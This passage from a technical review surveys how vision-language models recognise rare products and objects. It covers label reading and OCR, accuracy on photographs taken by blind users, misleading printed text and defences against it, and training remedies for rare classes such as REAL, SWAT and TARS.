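At least one of the two classifiers was right for 98.0% of the pictures. It follows that both were right for 86.0% and exactly one for 12.0%, so the picture and the text often made up for each other's mistakes. Both were wrong for the remaining 2.0%, compared with about 0.6% if their mistakes had been unrelated. Some products are hard for both, especially those that come in several sizes. For example, one product came in packs of 250 and 290 grams, and an advertisement gave the larger size as "250g + 40g".

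The researchers suggest giving a person the picture and the three most likely products when the two classifiers disagree. The correct product was among the top three for 99.2% of the pictures.

Leaflets are an easier case than a packet in a kitchen, because much of their text is the retailer's own description, printed clearly beside the product. It often includes details, such as the weight, that are hard to see on the package. The products also weren't rare for these classifiers, since each product had 40 training examples.

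#### Fewer examples of each product

Pettersson, Riveiro and Löfström (2024), in *Multimodal fine-grained grocery product recognition using image and OCR text*, studied a problem closer to that of rare products. They collected groceries that differ only in small details and trained models on the pictures, on text from the packages, and on both. The models trained on both did better than those trained on either alone, especially when there were few training examples, as one would expect if text makes up for a lack of pictures.

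*A Visual RAG Pipeline* reports a later leaflet test with 367 products and ten training pictures of each. An image classifier scored 84.4%, and a classifier that used only OCR text scored 74.2%. The image classifier confused advertisements for Öttinger and Maisel's, two German brewers that a reader could easily tell apart by name. The text classifier made different mistakes, such as putting a Südzucker powdered sugar in the class for Diamant jam sugar, perhaps because words for sugar dominate both texts.

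The classifier did worse with text than with pictures here, but it had to learn from ten examples which words belong to which product. Matching text against written product names doesn't need those examples, so the low score is better evidence of how well a classifier learns from little text than of how well looking up a name works.

The study's full system combines text, pictures and a generative VLM. It finds the five database entries most similar to the new advertisement and picks the most common product among them. It then prompts GPT-4o-mini with up to three sample advertisements for that product, along with their data, to get the new advertisement's details, including barcode numbers. The system scored 86.8%, 2.4 points above the image classifier, but it isn't clear how much of that gain came from the text, because the system also added retrieval and a much more capable model.

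### Wine labels, where OCR made things worse

Huang tested whether OCR helps identify wines, whose labels are mostly writing, using photographs that users had uploaded to the wine app Vivino. The main test had 1,000 wines, each with a single reference photograph, and 4,295 other photographs to match to those wines. SigLIP 2 matched 94.7% of the other photographs to the right wine without extra training or OCR.

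In a smaller preliminary test, SigLIP 2 identified 94 out of 100 photographs correctly. Huang then used EasyOCR to read the labels and reordered SigLIP 2's top five candidates by how well their text matched the label text. This reduced the number correct to 88, or to 84 with ten or twenty candidates.

Several features of the method may explain the loss. The photographs were only about 35 kilobytes each and often showed reflections on the bottle. The dataset had no written names for most of the wines, so the system had to compare one OCR reading with another, and errors in either could spoil a match. The system also ranked the shortlist by text alone. The combination rule would have kept the visual score, so a poor reading would have been less likely to overturn a good visual match.

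SigLIP 2 may also have been using the lettering already, in which case OCR would have added little new information. DINO, an older and smaller model trained on images without captions, got only 34.1% of the main test right. Training on captions could have taught SigLIP 2 to respond to print, but the two models differ in too many other ways for this comparison to prove it.

Huang also tried a more cautious second check that compared small visual details instead of text. It changed the answer only when SigLIP 2's top two candidates were almost tied and the new candidate matched far more details. On 300 other photographs, this raised the number of correct answers from 283 to 285, a difference that could be chance. But it changed only one correct answer to a wrong one, and a text check could use similar conditions.

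Reading the label should help with some of the remaining errors. Huang looked at 50 of SigLIP 2's 226 mistakes in the main test, and 11 were confusions between labels with the same layout. Producers often reuse a design and change only the wine's name or the year, so the labels differ by only a few letters or digits.

In another 21 of the 50, the label in the user's photograph looked different from the one in the reference photograph. OCR should help with a redesigned label if the name has stayed the same. But for one Cava, which accounted for 31 of the 226 mistakes, the reference showed a supermarket's own brand, while users had photographed the producer's labels. Even a perfect reading would not match text that isn't in the reference, so the catalogue needs correcting first.

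### Photographs in which the label is hard to read

Removing the text is another way to test how much reading the label helps. This often happens by accident in photographs taken by blind and low-vision people, where part of the label is blurred, sideways or outside the frame.

Garg and colleagues first asked 86 blind and low-vision people about the AI tools they use to identify products. The most frequent problem was an accurate description that left out something essential, such as the brand or flavour. Outright errors could be dangerous. One person's tool had identified canned pears as canned peaches, and her husband is severely allergic to peaches. Still, over 45% of the participants said they mostly or almost always rely on AI to read medicine labels.

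The researchers then took photographs from VizWiz, a public collection of pictures taken by blind people. They kept those that contained some text and that most sighted annotators could describe, then removed any whose product they could not identify with certainty. Of the 1,859 that remained, 729 were clean and 1,130 had problems. Each of the four VLMs described every photograph. The researchers marked all 7,436 descriptions by hand without knowing which model had written them, and counted a description as correct only if it gave the right product, brand and variety.

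The table shows the percentage that each model got right.

| Photographs | Number | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 3.2 | Molmo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 729 | 98.5 | 95.7 | 86.1 | 86.8 |
| All with problems | 1,130 | 74.9 | 71.7 | 44.1 | 36.1 |
| Blur only | 143 | 78.3 | 79.0 | 49.7 | 51.7 |
| Bad framing only | 250 | 83.6 | 76.4 | 55.6 | 49.6 |
| Rotation only | 55 | 89.1 | 87.3 | 70.9 | 34.5 |
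| Several problems | 670 | 69.4 | 66.9 | 36.1 | 27.8 |

GPT-4.1, the best of the four models, scored about 98% on clean photographs, 75% on those with problems and 69% on those with several. Photographs with several problems made up over a third of the set, so they aren't rare for blind users. Llama and Molmo date from 2024 and the other two models from 2025, so newer models may do better.

#### Signs that the models depend on text

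Rotation comes closest to separating reading from other kinds of recognition. Turning a packet on its side leaves its colours and pictures intact but makes the words harder to read. Molmo's accuracy fell from 86.8% to 34.5%, while GPT-4.1's fell by less than ten points. The comparison is rough because vision encoders may also process sideways pictures less accurately, and rotation was the only problem in just 55 photographs.

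In a statistical analysis of all four models, clean photographs dominated by a text panel, such as a nutrition table, had 43% lower odds of a correct answer. (The odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong.) The same analysis implies that in badly framed photographs, a text panel raised the odds by about a third. Garg and colleagues suggest that a long description can reveal what the product is when the brand name is out of view.

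Two photographs of Honey Nut Cheerios show the effect of hiding part of a product's name. The cereal's bee mascot is visible in both. All four models identified the cereal when most of its name was in the frame. In the other photograph, which hides more of the text, GPT-4.1 and Gemini still identified it, but Llama described Heinz baked beans. Molmo named Froot Loops, even though it mentioned the bee and read the slogan "America's Favorite Cereal".

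Models also tend to fill in words they can't see. On a packet of McCormick guacamole seasoning, the variety name, "Great Guacamole", was cut off after "Great". GPT-4.1 and Llama called it "Great Sample", and Gemini called it "Great American Potato". All three got the brand right, because that part of the label was legible. Molmo reported the word "Great" and noted that the rest was only partly visible, which didn't count as correct but wasn't false.

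Text size also affects how much of a label a model can read. On a blurred box of Chewy Lemonhead & Friends sweets, Llama and Molmo read the large word "Lemonhead" but missed the smaller words that identify the variety. This is a particular problem for SKUs, because the flavour or strength is often in the smallest print on the package.

#### Legible pictures or legible letters?

These results don't show how much text helps with rare products, because most of the brands are common American ones, and GPT-4.1 and Gemini identified nearly all of them in clean photographs. The study also doesn't isolate the effect of text. Blur softens pictures and logos as well as letters, and bad framing may cut off the mascot along with the name. The researchers chose only photographs that contained text, so they had no unlabelled packages for comparison.

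A correct brand name doesn't prove that a model read it. *Vision Language Models Map Logos to Text via Semantic Entanglement* (2025) reports that VLMs can't reliably separate reading visible text from recognising a brand. A model can answer "McDonald's" when shown a drawing of golden arches with no letters. Earlier work reviewed in *From Unlearning to UNBRANDING* (2025) found that models also recognise brands by characteristic shapes and textures. The study by Garg and colleagues therefore shows that VLMs depend on legible photographs, but only suggests that they depend on legible text.

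Researchers could separate the two with Steinberg and Gal's technique of painting out the text. They could remove the lettering from clean product photographs, leave the colours, shapes and mascots in place, and ask a VLM to name each product with and without its text. If reading matters most for rare products, removing the text should reduce accuracy much more for the local bottler's cola than for Coca-Cola.

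## When does printed text lead the model to the wrong object?

A label helps only if it belongs to the object, the model reads it as printed, and the words the model reports are there. Researchers have measured failures of all three kinds. They have also found ways to make models ignore text, but these could most impair recognition of rare products, because the text is often all that identifies them.

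### Words that name something else

CLIP learned to read as a by-product of matching pictures with captions. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) found that some of its neurons, the single units of the network, respond to a concept both in pictures and in writing. One responds to both piggy banks and the string "$$$", according to OpenAI's summary of the work, *Multimodal neurons*.

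Because the same neuron can respond to an object and to its name, a handwritten word can lead the model to misname the object it appears on. When an apple had a note reading "iPod" attached to it, CLIP labelled it an iPod. The Decoder's *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans* describes a case in which the word "pizza" caused a dog to be labelled as a pizza.

The apple test is slightly unfair because the picture contains both an apple and the word "iPod", and CLIP had to choose one name from a list. It might well have chosen "an apple with a note saying iPod" if that had been on the list, so the error doesn't prove that CLIP failed to recognize the apple. But a system that identifies products also has to choose one name, and it can make the same mistake.

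#### The SCAM benchmark

In *SCAM*, Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025) measured this weakness on a larger scale. Nine people photographed objects next to sticky notes bearing unrelated words, such as a clock beside a note reading "taxi". The 1,162 photographs cover 660 kinds of object and 206 words. The researchers also made a copy of each photograph with the word painted over in the note's colour. Each model had to choose between the object's name and the written word.

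Across 99 contrastive models, accuracy was on average 26 percentage points lower with the handwriting than without it. The table gives results (in per cent) for two of these models and six of the generative VLMs the researchers also tested.

| Model | Writing painted over | Writing visible |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's CLIP, large version | 99.2 | 33.9 |
| SigLIP, medium version | 99.2 | 81.4 |
| LLaVA-1.6, 7 billion parameters | 97.5 | 58.4 |
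| LLaVA-1.6, 34 billion | 99.0 | 84.9 |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 99.1 | 52.0 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 97.4 | 81.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3 | 91.1 |
| GPT-4o | 99.5 | 96.8 |

CLIP had only two options, so its score of 33.9% means it chose the written word about twice as often as the object. Both LLaVA models use this version of CLIP as their vision encoder, so a larger language model seems to make up for much of the encoder's weakness. But size alone doesn't guarantee this, since Llama 3.2 has 90 billion parameters and scored only 71.0%.

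Scores on the photographs with writing also depend on the training data. One contrastive design scored from 68% to 92% across datasets, including 80.1% with a smaller version of DataComp and 68.4% with a larger one. Perhaps the model learned to read better from the larger dataset, which would also make it easier to mislead, but the paper doesn't test that.

The better commercial models now have little trouble with these photographs. In *QuISE*, Lu, Yin and Huang (August 2026) reported 99% accuracy for GPT-4.1-mini, but only 79% for InternVL3.5-8B, a small open model.

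#### Why related words do more harm

The notes in SCAM can name something very different from the object, as with a clock and a taxi, which makes them easy to discount. Lu and colleagues also tested models on pictures with misleading text that a VLM had written to suit each picture. GPT-4.1-mini scored 54.8% on this set and InternVL3.5-8B scored 4.5%.

They then tested what about the text causes the errors, using 600 pictures from three benchmarks. Two VLMs averaged 88.9% accuracy on the pictures without misleading text and 57.1% with it. Changing how the text looked, for instance by blurring it slightly or using another font, raised accuracy only to 64.6%. Changing or removing its meaning raised accuracy to 86.6%, so the errors come mainly from what the words mean.

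Another experiment used 1,810 pictures to compare different replacement words. Words misled the model mainly when they could answer the question. For example, when someone asks what colour a cloth is, the name of a wrong colour can mislead the model, but an unrelated word has little effect, whether or not it fits the rest of the picture.

#### Jars, adverts and the packet next door

Printed text can mislead a model without anyone intending it. A coffee jar refilled with lentils still has "coffee" on it, which correctly describes the jar but not its contents. A mug may carry an advert for a soft drink. In a photograph of a crowded shelf, the most legible name may be on the neighbouring packet. Westerhoff and colleagues point out that sticky notes are also common in offices, classrooms and shops.

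The findings of Lu and colleagues suggest that a "half price" sticker is probably harmless, because it isn't a possible name for the product. The brand name on the next packet is riskier, because shops put similar goods together, which makes it a plausible name. An old label on a reused jar is also large, and in SCAM, accuracy fell as the note took up more of the picture.

Cropping the photograph to a single package would remove the name on the neighbouring package but not the old label on the jar. These are inferences, because neither study tested jars or shop shelves. Neither study tested rare objects separately either, but by the combination rule in the previous section, misleading text should do the most harm when the visual evidence is weakest, as it usually is for rare objects.

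### Unusual words that become familiar ones

Even when the label belongs to the product, a VLM may not copy it letter by letter. In the Amazon study *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*, Lee, Mohta and colleagues (2026) altered some of the words in 1,706 English documents from arXiv and GitHub, turned the pages into images, and asked each system to transcribe them without adding anything.

The researchers altered words by replacing their letters with random ones ("standard" became "xkpmewqi"), shuffling the inner letters ("sdanartd"), or swapping some letters for similar-looking ones ("stsnbard"). They scored each transcript by word-level F1, the harmonic mean of the share of the transcript's words that were on the page and the share of the page's words that were in the transcript.

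The table shows how F1 changed on the arXiv documents, in percentage points, compared with the unaltered pages.

| System | Random letters | Shuffled letters | Similar-looking letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL, 4 billion parameters | −9.9 | −11.4 | −14.2 |
| Qwen3-VL, 235 billion | −1.9 | −6.5 | −12.4 |
| DeepSeek-OCR 2 | −4.7 | −8.7 | −8.5 |
| GLM-OCR | +0.5 | +0.2 | −1.6 |
| Tesseract | −0.8 | +0.4 | −0.2 |

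The two Qwen models are general VLMs, while DeepSeek-OCR 2 and GLM-OCR are built for reading documents. Tesseract, a conventional OCR program, never lost more than about a point. About 12% of the words in these documents had changed, so the Qwen models' drop of 12 to 14 points means they got a large share of the altered words wrong.

When the larger Qwen model misread a word in which letters had been replaced by similar-looking ones, it gave the original word 80% of the time, in effect correcting the spelling. It did so 69% of the time for shuffled words and under 1% for random letters. Its transcripts still had most of the individual letters right. On the pages with similar-looking letters, a measure of character accuracy fell by only 3.1 points.

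#### What this could mean for brand names

The larger Qwen model lost only 1.9 points on random letters, so it can copy a string it has never seen. A brand name that resembles no known word may therefore be fairly safe. The risk should be greatest for a name one or two letters away from a familiar one. If a small company sold a lemonade called "Spryte", a VLM might report "Sprite", especially if the can were also green.

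This kind of error is harder to catch than an ordinary misreading. A garbled name such as "Diamanb Gellerzucker" matches no product exactly, and a search that tolerates small errors can still find the right one. But if the model answered "Sprite" for a can labelled something else, the answer would match a catalogue entry exactly, so nothing would reveal the mistake.

The study used documents, and the effect could be weaker or stronger on packages. A drinks can has few sentences to help a model guess a missing word, but its colours and shapes may suggest a familiar brand just as strongly. The only general VLMs in the study were the two Qwen models, so others may behave differently. Correcting the spelling can also help, for example when a scratch has damaged a letter in a well-known name.

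*Vision Language Models Map Logos to Text via Semantic Entanglement* provides some evidence that models often give a familiar brand name when a logo's lettering is too ornate to read. For the handwritten logo of the fashion label agnès b., they tended to name well-known brands beginning with "a".

### Text that is not there

The same study also used a large logo collection to measure how often models reported words in logos that have a symbol but no letters. OpenAI's o3 did so for 53% of these logos, Gemini 2.5 Pro for 54%, Qwen3-VL for 56% and LLaVA-1.6 for 66%. All four scored over 99% at reading logos made up only of text.

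Telling the models to extract only visible text did not stop this, and blurring, flipping or rotating the logos did not stop it either. The logos' colour made no clear difference.

Whether the answer "McDonald's" counts as an error depends on the question. It is a good answer if someone asks which company uses the golden arches, but a bad one if they ask what the sign says. The difference matters when another program treats the reported text as evidence.

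Suppose a local bottler's cola has its name turned away from the camera, so only a white swirl shows on the red label. A VLM guesses Coca-Cola from the colours, then reports that the label reads "Coca-Cola". A system that combines the visual guess with the reported text would count the same evidence twice. A separate OCR program would be less likely to report the name, because it works from letter shapes rather than the product's overall appearance.

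Like symbols, names cut off by the edge of the frame can lead the model to the wrong object, as with the "Great Sample" guacamole seasoning.

To find the source of the invented text, the researchers examined LLaVA-1.6's projector, which links its vision encoder to its language model. They trained a simple classifier to predict from the projector's output whether LLaVA would report text in a symbol. They set to zero the 32 numbers in each of the projector's output vectors that the classifier relied on most. The rate of invented text fell by 29.6 percentage points, while accuracy on logos with real text fell by 3.2 points. Zeroing 32 randomly chosen numbers changed almost nothing. This suggests a model could stop inventing text and still read, although the researchers tested only logos and one model.

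### How text travels through the models

Misleading printed words are harder to handle than words the model invents, because the model has read the printed words correctly. Several teams have therefore tried to find and block the route that text takes through a model.

#### Attention heads in CLIP

In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) traced how printed text influences five versions of CLIP. CLIP's image encoder gathers information from all parts of the picture into one summary vector, which CLIP compares with the candidate texts. The researchers added words to ImageNet pictures and trained probes to identify either the object or the word from the summary vector at each layer. Information about the object built up gradually, while information about the word appeared abruptly in the second half of the layers. By the last layer, a probe could identify the word more than 99% of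 the time.

Attention heads carry this information into the summary vector. To find the ones responsible, the researchers added text at a known place in 10,000 photographs and gave each head $h$ a score:

$$T_h = \sum_{x} \frac{\sum_{t \in \text{text}} A_{h,t}(x)}{\sum_{t} A_{h,t}(x)}$$

Here $A_{h,t}(x)$ is the head's attention to patch $t$ of picture $x$ when it updates the summary vector. The fraction is the share of that attention on patches with text. A few heads in the later layers scored much higher than the rest.

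The researchers then went down the ranking and switched off each head whose removal improved accuracy on pictures with misleading words. They stopped before accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by one point. In total, they switched off between 4.5% and 10.1% of the heads, depending on the model. On a 100-class version of ImageNet with misleading words added, accuracy rose by 17 to 22 points. Without the added words, it changed by less than one point.

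These heads respond to text in general, not just to misleading text. The highest-scoring head in the smallest model also reacted to watermarks and copyright notices in ordinary ImageNet pictures. Switching such heads off therefore makes the models worse at reading. With the heads off, the smallest model's accuracy at picking the word in a picture from a short list fell from 55.5% to 25.0%, and the largest model's fell from 74.8% to 54.5%. Hufe and colleagues say that the altered models are unsuitable for tasks that benefit from reading. Grocery recognition is one of those tasks.

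*Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes a later, more selective method. It first records how strongly each text-carrying head normally responds to pictures without text, then suppresses a head only when its response is far above that level. Pictures without text therefore pass through almost unchanged. But the legible name on a biscuit packet should also produce a strong response, and the method can detect text but cannot check whether it is true.

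#### Removing the text signal from generative VLMs

Switching off attention heads in CLIP may not protect a generative VLM that uses CLIP as its encoder from misleading printed text, because models such as LLaVA also use the vectors of individual image patches, which can carry the text to the language model.

Steinberg and Gal, who located the layers where text has its largest effect, also tested what happens when they remove that effect. They found the directions $p_1, \dots, p_N$ along which a model's internal vectors change most when a picture contains text, then subtracted the part of each vector $h$ that lies along them:

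$$h' = h - \sum_{i=1}^{N} (h \cdot p_i)\, p_i$$

For example, if $h$ is $(3, 4)$ and the only text direction is $(1, 0)$, the result is $(0, 4)$. The component in the other direction is unchanged.

Removing three directions from each of five middle layers in Qwen3-VL-4B lowered its accuracy at reading text by 76 points. Its accuracy at counting objects rose from 91.4% to 98.3%, while its scores for spatial reasoning and general questions fell by one or two points. Steinberg and Gal suggest that reading competes with other visual processing for space in the model's vectors.

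That explanation needs more support. The 6.9-point gain is the best result from 14 settings, and several others made counting worse, one by 18.5 points. Two of the paper's tables also give different counting scores for some of the same settings. The result does not hold for every model design either. Removing a single direction from an early layer of InternVL3.5 lowered its counting score from 78.9% to 69.2% and its spatial reasoning score from 69.2% to 25.0%, apparently because text and other visual information are not yet separate in that layer. The study did not test object naming.

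Blocking the heads that read text can also impair text-only tasks, since many of these heads copy words from written input. *From Retrieval to Recognition* reports that switching off 20 text-reading heads in Qwen2-VL reduced the share of words the model recovered in a text-only copying task from 91% to 36%. A similar change in Qwen3-VL reduced it only from 100% to 97%.

### What does ignoring text cost?

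The simplest defence is to use a program that finds and blurs the text in a picture, which requires no access to the model's internals. When Hufe and colleagues tested this for comparison, it protected all five CLIP models from misleading words better than switching off attention heads did. It barely affected accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures, where text seldom matters, but on a shelf of groceries it would blur every label, removing text that can help identify the products.

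QuISE, the defence that Lu and colleagues propose, tries to keep text that the model needs. It works in these steps:

1. The VLM answers the question from the original picture.
2. The system finds any text that might affect the answer.
3. It makes two copies of the picture and replaces that text with a different irrelevant word in each.
4. The VLM answers the question again for both copies.
5. If the two new answers agree, the system uses that answer. Otherwise it keeps the original one.

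QuISE replaces the text in several copies of a picture and checks whether the model's answers agree. If the answer depends on the text, the copies should lead to different answers or none, and QuISE keeps the original reading. With Qwen2.5-VL-7B, QuISE raised accuracy on pictures with misleading text from 46.8% to 78.0%. On questions that require reading, the model kept 80% of its usual score, compared with 40% with only one edited copy and no check for agreement. Deleting the text instead of replacing it protected the three open models slightly better, but they kept 37 to 42 percentage points less of their usual score on reading questions.

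These figures give a rough idea of when such a defence is worth having. QuISE corrected 74% of the errors that misleading text had caused in Qwen2.5-VL, and it lost about 20% of the score on questions that need reading. Let $e$ be the share of photographs in which text causes an error, and $r$ the share that the model gets right only by reading. The defence then helps overall if

$$0.74\,e > 0.20\,r$$

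or if $e$ is more than about a quarter of $r$. Suppose that a model identifies 300 out of 1,000 product photographs only by reading the label. The defence would lose about 60 of these, so misleading text would have to cause at least 80 errors for it to pay off. That seems unlikely for ordinary photographs of single packages, where most of the text belongs to the product. It might be true of crowded shelves.

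The calculation probably overstates how well the defence works on rare products. Suppose the VLM correctly reads the local bottler's name on a red-labelled cola. QuISE replaces the name with "harbour" in one copy of the image and "velvet" in the other. Neither word identifies the product, so the VLM relies on the bottle's shape and colours and may well answer "Coca-Cola" both times. If it does, the two answers agree, and the system replaces the correct name with "Coca-Cola".

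This risk is greater for a rare product that looks like a famous one than for a question about a street sign. Without the text, the product still suggests an obvious answer that both copies can share, while the sign usually doesn't. Lu and colleagues found no loss of accuracy when models named aircraft, food and ImageNet objects, but their tests would not reveal this problem because the model doesn't need the text in those pictures.

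## What else reduces errors on rare objects?

When the label is missing or out of view, a developer can reduce errors by giving the model a more familiar name for the object, showing it more pictures of the rare class, giving such classes more weight in training, or letting it look the object up. Better filtering of the original training data also helps, as the grocery results showed, but only the model's maker can do that.

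### A more familiar name

A model may recognise an object better under a more common name, as with "ATM" and "cash machine". Parashar and colleagues used this in a remedy called REAL (retrieval-augmented learning). In its simpler half, they take the synonyms they had collected from ChatGPT and replace each class name with the one that appears most often in the training captions. For example, "bank swallow" becomes "sand martin", and the flower "thorn apple" becomes "datura".

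A common synonym can still be a bad choice. ChatGPT suggested "big cat" for "tiger", but a model could confuse "big cat" with "tabby cat". The researchers therefore keep a synonym only if its text vector is closer to its own class name than to any other name on the list.

With a CLIP model trained on LAION-400M, using the synonyms as class names raised average accuracy on eight test sets from 62.6% to 66.0%. The gain was 8.6 percentage points on flowers but only 0.7 on ImageNet. Finding the synonyms costs about ten US cents per 1,000 classes, and the model needs no further training. The method can't help with an object that has only one name, such as a new biscuit.

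### More pictures of the rare class

The other half of REAL deals with a shortage of examples. Parashar and colleagues use the synonyms to retrieve up to 500 pictures per class from the model's own training data. This limit stops common classes from dominating. They train a linear classifier on the vectors that CLIP produces for these pictures and for the class names, while CLIP itself stays fixed. Finally, they add the classifier's weights $W$ to the text vectors of the class names, $W_{\text{text}}$:

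$$\bar{W} = W + W_{\text{text}}$$

A picture's score for a class therefore depends on both the retrieved pictures and the class name. A classifier trained on the retrieved pictures alone averaged 62.4% on nine test sets, slightly below CLIP's 62.7% without retrieval. Combining the pictures with the names raised the average to 68.5%.

The gains on rare classes differ from that average. This table shows average accuracy in per cent, with rare classes defined as the least frequent fifth of the classes in each test set. The last column excludes a set of satellite pictures.

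| Method | Common classes | Rare classes | Rare classes, no satellite pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original names | 65.7 | 52.5 | 56.1 |
| Most frequent synonyms | 67.8 | 56.9 | 58.7 |
| Synonyms and retrieved pictures | 72.5 | 56.0 | 60.6 |

Across the nine sets combined, adding pictures appears to give slightly lower accuracy on rare classes than changing the names alone. This is due to the satellite set, where accuracy on the two rarest classes fell from 41.9% to 19.2% and the search found at most one picture for some classes. On the other sets, retrieved pictures improved accuracy on rare classes, but unevenly. Rare birds gained 10.3 points and rare aircraft only 1.6.

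The method is cheap. For ImageNet, retrieval took six hours and training took two minutes on one graphics card.

#### A few good photographs

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Few-Shot Recognition via Stage-Wise Retrieval-Augmented Finetuning*, extended this work to cases where someone has labelled 4 to 16 pictures of each class. They found that retrieval still produced too few pictures of rare classes, and that the retrieved pictures looked different from the test pictures. A classifier could correctly identify which of the two sets a picture came from about 90% of the time.

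The SWAT method first trains the image encoder on retrieved and labelled pictures together. It then retrains only the last layer on the labelled pictures, because every class has the same number of them. The table gives average accuracy on nine test sets with 16 labelled pictures per class. In the table, "rare" means the 10% of classes with the fewest retrieved pictures.

| Pictures used to train the encoder | Common classes | Rare classes | All |
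|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved only | 67.8 | 55.3 | 66.5 |
| Labelled only | 77.0 | 75.1 | 76.8 |
| Both (SWAT) | 78.7 | 74.1 | 78.2 |

SWAT had the best average, but its advantage came from the common classes. On rare ones, training on 16 labelled pictures alone did as well, as the one-point difference is within the variation between training runs. For the rarest classes, a handful of suitable photographs apparently helps more than a search through 400 million web pictures. With 200 bird species, training on the labelled pictures took 20 minutes, while SWAT took an hour for retrieval and two and a half hours for training.

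*Active Learning via Vision-Language Model Adaptation with Open Data* (2025) proposes a way to choose which photographs people should label. The method first selects photographs of classes that are scarce in the model's training data, because those classes are probably also scarce among the unlabelled photographs.

### Adding knowledge of chosen classes to a generative VLM

REAL and SWAT work with contrastive models. *Seeing Clearly, Reasoning Confidently* (Hu, Ni and colleagues, 2026) presents an add-on for generative VLMs that leaves the VLM unchanged. In the paper's main example, LLaVA-1.5 called a bollard in a street scene a traffic light. The model's attention was spread over the picture, with little on the bollard.

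The researchers first learn one vector, called a class embedding, for each class. They crop objects out of the training pictures and run the crops through DINOv3, a vision model. They also ask a language model for synonyms and visual details, such as "padded seat" for a stroller, and use more varied descriptions for classes with fewer pictures. Training then pulls the crops and descriptions of each class towards the same vector.

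The add-on uses these vectors in two ways. A small network called an adapter adjusts the picture's patches before the language model processes them:

$$\hat{V} = V + \text{Attention}(V, W)$$

Here $V$ holds the patch vectors and $W$ the class embeddings, so each patch receives information from the classes it resembles. The system also compares the patches with every class embedding and adds the three best matches to the user's prompt as hints.

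Hu and colleagues tested the add-on on CODA-LM, a set of driving scenes with unusual objects. GPT graded each answer from 1 to 100 by its similarity to a reference answer, so the scores aren't percentages of correct names. Barriers are among the rarer categories in the set, and traffic cones are among the more common.

| Model | All, before | All, after | Barriers, before | Barriers, after | Cones, before | Cones, after |
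|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 46.5 | 72.8 | 39.3 | 68.3 | 54.5 | 84.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 67.9 | 75.4 | 70.9 | 79.8 | 84.9 | 91.7 |
| InternVL3-8B | 65.4 | 74.2 | 59.7 | 76.4 | 73.3 | 85.8 |

Much of the gain isn't specific to rare objects, since cones improved about as much as barriers. The adapter was trained on 10,727 questions and answers from the same collection as the test, while the original models had no such training. It may have learned what kind of answers score well as well as what a bollard looks like. A model that other researchers had fine-tuned on CODA-LM scored slightly higher, at 77.7.

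Most of LLaVA's gain came from the adapter. LLaVA scored 70.2 with the adapter alone and 55.8 with hints alone. When the prompt listed every class instead of the three best matches, the score was only 50.3, and answers about signs and road users such as pedestrians got worse.

The add-on also raised scores on satellite pictures, from 20.9 to 33.2 for LLaVA-1.5-7B and from 37.4 to 48.2 for InternVL3. Ordinary fine-tuning raised LLaVA's score slightly more, to 34.7. The add-on's main advantage is therefore that it trains 33.6 million parameters instead of billions and runs on a single consumer graphics card.

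### Reinforcement learning that favours rare classes

A developer who can retrain the VLM itself can also use reinforcement learning. But GRPO, the standard method that ClueRL builds on, tends to improve common classes more than rare ones. *TARS* (Park, Kim and Ro, 2026) attributes this to how often each class comes up. If a species has only ten pictures, the model seldom gets to learn from it.

TARS gives pictures of such species more weight. Before reinforcement learning starts, it computes a "tailness" for each class $c$:

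$$t_c = \left(\frac{\bar{n}}{n_c}\,e_c\right)^{\gamma}$$

Here $n_c$ is the number of training pictures of the class, $\bar{n}$ is the average across all classes, and $e_c$ is the model's error rate on the class. The exponent $\gamma$ controls how much the classes differ, and is 0.75 for naming tasks. TARS then divides $t_c$ by the median across all classes. If the result is above 1, it multiplies the learning signal by that number. Otherwise it leaves the signal unchanged.

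Suppose classes have 100 pictures on average, and a rare squirrel has 10 pictures and an error rate of 60%. Its tailness is $6^{0.75} \approx 3.8$. If the median tailness is 0.6, each picture of this squirrel counts about 6.4 times as much as usual. If the model recognised the squirrel 95% of the time, its tailness would be $0.5^{0.75} \approx 0.6$, and its pictures would get no extra weight.

Park and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B to name squirrels, damselflies, birds and crop pests without a list of names to choose from. The table gives the score on rare classes first, then the overall score. Rare classes have fewer than 20 training pictures, or fewer than five for birds. For the pest scores, the model also had to locate each insect.

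| Training | Squirrels | Damselflies | Birds | Pests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 7.1 / 14.8 | 8.7 / 16.1 | 3.7 / 5.2 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| Fine-tuning on labelled pictures | 42.9 / 57.4 | 43.5 / 57.0 | 65.8 / 78.2 | 23.8 / 48.9 |
| Fine-tuning, then GRPO | 42.1 / 59.3 | 43.0 / 57.0 | 67.9 / 79.2 | 23.5 / 49.8 |
| Fine-tuning, then balanced GRPO | 52.4 / 62.0 | 47.8 / 57.5 | 71.3 / 79.3 | 31.2 / 49.6 |
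| Fine-tuning, then TARS | 48.4 / 62.7 | 46.4 / 59.0 | 70.7 / 79.9 | 27.7 / 50.7 |
| Balanced fine-tuning | 54.8 / 65.7 | 43.5 / 54.3 | 73.9 / 81.0 | 37.3 / 50.7 |
| Balanced fine-tuning, then TARS | 60.3 / 68.8 | 51.7 / 59.3 | 76.0 / 81.3 | 40.8 / 51.0 |

Ordinary fine-tuning on a few thousand labelled pictures produced by far the largest gain. Adding GRPO after fine-tuning did little for rare classes except birds, while TARS raised rare-class scores by 2.9 to 5.5 points over fine-tuning.

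A simpler remedy is balanced training, which shows the model every class equally often. Balanced GRPO beat TARS on rare classes in all four tests, though its overall scores were lower. Balanced fine-tuning, with no reinforcement learning, beat fine-tuning followed by TARS on rare classes in three of the four. A developer might start with balanced fine-tuning and then add TARS, a combination that gave the best results on rare classes in every test.

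The squirrel figures are less certain than they look. They are consistent with a test of only 108 pictures, 42 of them of rare species. If the test was that small, a gain of 5.5 points means two or three more pictures named correctly.

TARS has no effect when all the answers to a picture are equally wrong, because GRPO then has no better answer to reinforce. After fine-tuning, the model gave both right and wrong answers for 59% of the rare squirrel pictures, so there was no better answer to reinforce for the other 41%. The method therefore suits classes that a model recognises some of the time.

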